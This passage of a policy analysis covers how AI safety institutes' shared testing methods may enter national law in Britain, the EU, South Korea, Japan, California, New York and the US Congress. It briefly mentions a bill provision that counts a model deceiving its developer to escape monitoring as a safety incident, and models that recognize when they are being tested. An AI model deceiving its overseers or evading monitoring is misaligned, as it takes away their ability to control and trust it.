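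Tariffs have been more effective pressure than declarations. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened penalties for foreign taxes and regulations that discriminate against American companies. Canada withdrew its 3% digital services tax that June to keep trade talks going, and Pakistan suspended its own tax in July, according to Global Trade Alert. Britain has kept its tax, although Kirkwood reports that Burnham's government is willing to discuss it. A government that wanted compulsory AI testing would have to consider the same threat, whether or not it had signed an agreement on testing.

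### Why Britain still has no AI bill

Britain's delayed AI bill is the best case for studying the effect of political pressure. In July 2024, three months after Britain signed its testing memorandum with the United States, the new Labour government announced that it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful models. The memorandum had therefore not deterred Labour from planning legislation.

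In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill, which they had meant to publish before Christmas, because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration. The government said publicly that it was still committed to legislation but wanted to refine its proposals and hold a public consultation. Its explanation did not mention the US. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

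Burnham had suggested before taking office that he would support stronger enforcement, but according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his ministers were struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Later in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These powers would go beyond the incident reporting and infrastructure protection that the Cabinet Office had advertised, and would come close to the compulsory access that AISI lacks.

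The British government proposed powers over American companies within about two weeks of reportedly regaining early access to American models, even though the proposal could have provoked Washington.

On 30 November, Burnham urged other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then justified this approach to the BBC by saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass", according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI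 law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

Reynolds has a point about access. Apple and Meta both held AI products back from the EU in 2024 and blamed EU rules, and Britain is a much smaller market. But going without an AI law did not protect Britain's access either, since it still had no such law in September 2026, when AISI's early access to American models broke down.

The bill was probably delayed in part to please Washington. The 2025 evidence for this comes from a newspaper's sources, and the government never confirmed it. Reynolds spoke on the record, but he was describing a risk to model access in late 2026, which can't explain the original postponement. Copyright, a change of prime minister and disagreement among ministers also slowed the bill. None of these explanations involves the testing memorandum.

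### Do agreements take the place of laws?

One view is that testing agreements discourage legislation because they offer a substitute for it. A minister facing demands for a law can point to AISI, its foreign partners and the next summit. Officials may also hesitate to threaten legislation when companies are voluntarily giving them access to models. The British government's decision to put an international agreement before its own legislation supports this view. Earlier events support it less well, since Donelan opposed a law before she signed the UK–US memorandum, and Labour promised one after the memorandum was in effect.

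Supporters of the agreements welcome a different influence on legislation. Governments that have agreed on methods can write laws that refer to the same test, which spares developers duplicate work. The UK–Canada renewal of October 2026, with its "interoperable" standards, and the common framework in the Paris Declaration both have this purpose. So far, though, they are evidence only of what governments hope for. Governments that agree on a test also still have to make the most political choice, which is what result should block a model's release. Britain and Canada could use the same hacking test, but Britain might forbid the release of a model that passes 40% of the tasks while Canada allows anything below 60%.

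A more skeptical view is that the agreements make no difference because governments follow their domestic politics. South Korea signed its technology deal with Washington in October 2025 and still let its AI Basic Act take effect in January 2026. The EU belongs to the Network and enforces the AI Act. American policy changed sharply between Biden and Trump while the memorandum with Britain stayed in place. In Britain, disagreements within the cabinet explain the lack of an AI bill better than any clause in an international agreement does.

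This last view fits the existing memorandums best. They are too weak to bind anyone, and the countries that signed them have since regulated, or not, for their own reasons. The view is less convincing about dependence on American models, which a British minister now openly gives as a reason against a law. That dependence would exist even if Britain had never signed a memorandum, although an institute that relies on early access makes it more visible.

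The argument that international agreements become a substitute for legislation is strongest when the agreement does not exist yet. A signed memorandum gives ministers no reason to delay a bill, but the hope of a G20 agreement does, and negotiations among twenty governments can take years. Burnham's government could answer the suspicion that it is using the talks to avoid legislating by publishing a draft bill now, with the date on which it will introduce the bill if the G20 has not agreed.

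## How shared testing methods enter national law

If Burnham's government publishes an AI bill, its drafters will have to decide how developers must test their models. They could invent a method or cite one that the institutes have already agreed on. Citing an existing method saves time and can turn voluntary advice into a legal duty.

### From advice to duty

The Network recommends that evaluators report how uncertain a score is. Its members seem to settle such advice by consensus, so one determined government could probably block it.

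A standards body may then take up the advice. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on each draft. A draft passes only if two-thirds of the bodies participating in the work approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years, during which several generations of AI models may be released. Company employees sit on many of the committees that write the drafts. A regulator can skip this process by putting the advice into its own guidance, but that guidance applies only in its territory.

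Next, the method needs legal force. Parliament could require every developer to publish a confidence interval. It could instead presume that developers who publish one have complied, and let others show compliance another way. Or it could just ask developers to explain which standards they follow. Governments and large customers can also require a method through contracts, without legislation. For example, a hospital that buys an AI model can make a particular test a condition of payment.

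The developer then decides whether to comply, comply only on paper, or stay out of the market. If no official has the skill to check the results, a developer can satisfy a testing law with a badly designed test.

Legislators also have to decide whether later changes to the method apply automatically. If an Act refers to the Network's guidance "as updated", ten governments can change what British developers must do without asking Parliament. If it refers to the July 2026 edition, developers may still be following that edition in 2030. A common compromise is to let a minister or regulator approve each new version.

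World Trade Organization (WTO) members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. But this rule covers goods, and most frontier models reach customers as online services. For this purpose, an international standards body must also be open to all WTO members, which a network of ten members is not.

### The European Union

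The EU has the most complete route from shared testing methods to enforcement, because its AI Office both takes part in the Network and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not name any protocols. Developers can rely on a code of practice until a European standard exists, and those who later follow the standard will be presumed to comply. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage such codes "taking into account international approaches", so the codes could include the Network's methods.

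Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers should make a serious effort to elicit a model's abilities and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how they do so. The code probably affects Meta anyway, because officials can now compare Meta's practices with a written example of good practice.

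Article 92 provides a shorter route. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks or when the developer's information is insufficient. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who learned in the Network to hold back some test questions for the final score could, without any change to the law, use the same method on a company that never agreed to it.

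### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives its AI safety institute a legal basis. Under Article 12, the institute's tasks include research on evaluation methods, international cooperation, and support for the safety duties in Article 32. Those duties apply to models above a computing threshold that the government set at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI life cycle and send the results to the science ministry.

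The ministry decides how developers must do this and publishes the details, so a Network method would need only a ministerial notice to become part of South Korean regulation. The institute can only recommend the method. Enforcement is much weaker than in the EU. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

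Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require testing. Article 13 directs the government to prepare guidelines "in keeping with the intent of international norms" (in translation). Businesses must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the Act contains no penalties. It also does not name Japan's AI safety institute. The institute has published guides to evaluating models and to attacking them to find weaknesses, and a ministry buying an AI system could require those tests in the contract. For now, the tests seem more likely to become compulsory through such contracts than through the Act.

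### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but they do not have to follow any particular standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

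However, the developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If a company's framework says it will report a confidence interval for every test of hacking skills and the company then leaves one out, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. By including the Network's advice in its framework, the company has made that advice binding on itself. A cautious company lawyer will see this risk and promise as little as the law allows.

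New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same language after amendments earlier this year. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three states has its own AI safety institute, so officials there depend on outside expertise to judge the quality of a framework.

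California's SB 53 also allows a limited form of recognition. It lets the state's emergency services office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict, but it has no equivalent for a report to AISI or the EU's AI Office.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government has so far avoided making testing a legal requirement. President Trump's June order asks for a month of early access to models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials finished the August framework for hacking tests by its deadline and had begun to discuss next steps, Stanciuc reported, but they did not publish it.

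Because of that secrecy, foreign institutes can't adopt the testing methods, and states can't sensibly write them into law. On 9 September, a coalition organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Trump to release the text. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the framework "must be public". The administration's worry is reasonable, since publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. But it could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, as the developers of many private benchmarks do.

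The White House added an accord with developers on 29 September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will probably have to start from the companies' own safety frameworks. Anything the auditors write into their first contracts may be hard to remove later.

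The accord is voluntary, but it could still create obligations. If OpenAI's contract with its auditor specifies certain tests, either company could enforce that contract. The public could not enforce it, and the two companies could privately agree to change it, which would be harder to do with a law.

### Three bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three proposals in Congress would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

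| Proposal | Who would test | Standards | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Conditions for a license | Developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set by the government | Commerce secretary could block a release |

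The FRONTIER Act makes the clearest reference to international methods. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require a large developer to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The wording resembles California's but replaces "standards" with looser terms. The Network's guidance might count as a method even if no standards body adopted it, and so might a practice that a few companies developed and the rest of the industry copied.

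The same text could also bring shared testing methods into law through its rules for independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department that would assess the largest developers. An applicant must describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it intends to use. One applicant might, for example, copy the Network's advice to save 20–30% of the test questions for the final score. If the department approved that plan, the organization could lose its license if it skipped this step and seriously weakened its work by doing so. The Network's rule of thumb would then be a condition of a federal license, even though Congress had not mentioned the Network.

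The department would also have to revoke a license if advances in technology made the organization's methods obsolete, which is a sensible way to deal with outdated tests. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

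None of the nine sections of the July bill described in the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) provides for the recognition of foreign tests. The bill's predecessor, a draft called the Great American AI Act, included a title on research, development and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill has no such title. It defines a verification organization as one that operates "in interstate or foreign commerce", so a British testing firm might be able to apply for a license. But the firm would be working as an American licensee, so the United States would not be accepting a British result.

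The SAFE AI Act could give American testers powers closer to those of the EU's AI Office. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act could let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI staff could then use a method from a Network meeting to enforce American law. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST by statute, making such a body harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish.

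The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but does not mention international methods or foreign tests. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals does not mention them either. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it passed in January 2027, it would not be fully in force until mid-2028.

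Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would give the government the strongest reason to choose a testing method, because officials would need a basis for approving or refusing models. They could choose an entirely American method. The administration has rejected global governance of AI, and lawmakers in both parties might object to letting a foreign institute decide whether an American company can release a product.

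### When one country accepts another's test

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a test or inspection that another country's authority has carried out, so the company doesn't have to repeat it. This goes further than using the same method, because Britain and Canada could use identical tests and each still insist on running the test itself.

Medicine regulation is the most encouraging precedent. American and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of the factories that make most human medicines. They signed their first agreement in 1998, but its provisions on inspections didn't work across the EU until 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed each EU country's inspectors separately before accepting their work. Under a confidentiality commitment, the two sides can exchange full inspection reports, including trade secrets. Each can still inspect a factory itself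 and decides for itself whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

Regulators can also stop trusting each other. Europe and the United States normally accept much of each other's work on certifying aircraft. But after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, European regulators reviewed the redesigned plane themselves and cleared it about two months after the Americans did. An agreement that prohibited an independent review would have been hard to defend to passengers.

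Suppose that AISI finds a model unable to carry out a serious attack on a power grid, and Canada considers accepting the result. Canadian officials would first want to know whether the model on sale is the one AISI tested. A developer can update a model's weights, connect it to new tools or relax a safeguard in an afternoon, whereas a drug factory changes slowly and keeps records of its changes. Recognition would therefore have to cover a specific version of the model and set out which changes require a new test.

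They would also want the detailed results, which AISI's contract with the developer might prevent it from sending. And they would need a reason beyond reputation to trust AISI's testers. The Network has no process for assessing testers as the United States assessed European drug inspectors. In the 2024 pilot, a software fault affected Singapore's first math score, and a country that had accepted the score without checking it would have accepted the error.

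Differences in legal definitions would cause further problems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that countries and US states disagree about key definitions and scope, and that such details have delayed legislation before. If Canada defined a dangerous capability as the ability to help an expert, and Britain defined it as the ability to help a beginner, AISI could correctly determine whether a model met Britain's definition without establishing whether it met Canada's.

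The most basic thing missing is a legal requirement to test. Recognition of a foreign test result saves a company from repeating a test it would otherwise have to take. No Canadian law requires developers to have a frontier model tested before release, so a British result has no Canadian test to replace. If several countries made testing compulsory, developers would have a much stronger reason to ask for recognition, and governments would have something to offer them in return.

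Article 39 of the EU's AI Act is a partial model. It allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain products used in medicine. These bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones or an equivalent standard. The article doesn't cover the evaluation of frontier models under Article 55.

Computer security may be a better guide than medicines. Under an arrangement called Common Criteria, about thirty countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. They generally have to accept a certificate only if it comes from a less demanding evaluation or is based on requirements they wrote together. Governments still check equipment for their most sensitive systems themselves. AI institutes could divide the work similarly, for example by accepting each other's tests of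 whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud in Korean, but running their own tests of whether it helps with biological weapons.

The institutes already use each other's work a little. In the joint exercises, other members relied on Kenya to grade answers in Kiswahili because their own staff couldn't. Written rules for when one institute may use another's grading would be a modest start and wouldn't require a new law.

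### Do the laws follow the institutes or the companies?

The wording of several laws supports the view that the institutes influence legislation. European and Japanese laws refer to international approaches or norms, Californian law refers to international standards, and the South Korean Act gives its institute the tasks of cooperating abroad and supporting the domestic safety rules. Governments seem to have written their laws so that they can adopt shared methods.

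The Network's first detailed guidance came in July 2026, too late to have shaped the AI laws of the EU, South Korea or California. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, five months before the Network first met. South Korea's parliament passed its Act that December, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Network's early joint tests could still have influenced some officials.

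Anthropic published its first policy linking safety measures to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, before the British or American institute existed. OpenAI followed that December, and 16 companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar frameworks. California's SB 53 then made publishing one a legal duty. For companies that already had a framework, the law mostly changed the consequences of breaking it.

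Developers have also tried to influence federal law directly. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

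Legislators also copy one another. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft of the federal bill differed from the Californian and New York laws in several definitions. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require a catastrophe to arise from a "single incident" or count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a safety incident. The July text added both provisions, which brought the bill closer to the state laws. Those laws already resembled the companies' frameworks.

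The developers' influence explains much less about the most demanding proposals. No company invited government evaluators to work permanently in its offices with the power to stop a release, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. In a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy coalition had asked the Senate in September for mandatory standards written by "the government, not AI companies". The summer's incidents gave that request more force. Article 92 of the EU's Act also goes beyond voluntary practice, because a developer can't decline the evaluation.

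Government institutes have also partly shaped the companies' practice. Anthropic changed its safeguards after British and American testers attacked them, and several outside evaluators use AISI's Inspect software. A future law that required "industry best practice" might therefore include methods that began in a government institute and reached the companies through joint work.

On the evidence so far, companies' frameworks have probably influenced the text of the laws more than the Network has, especially in the United States. The Network has its best chance of influence when officials fill in the details. Terms such as "state of the art" and "widely-accepted methods" don't specify how many questions an inspector should ask or what to do if a model recognizes the test. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first rules, which is too short to develop new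 testing methods. Officials would have to adopt existing ones, and the Network's guidance is free, public and partly American. But the companies will also have methods to offer, and many more people to explain them.
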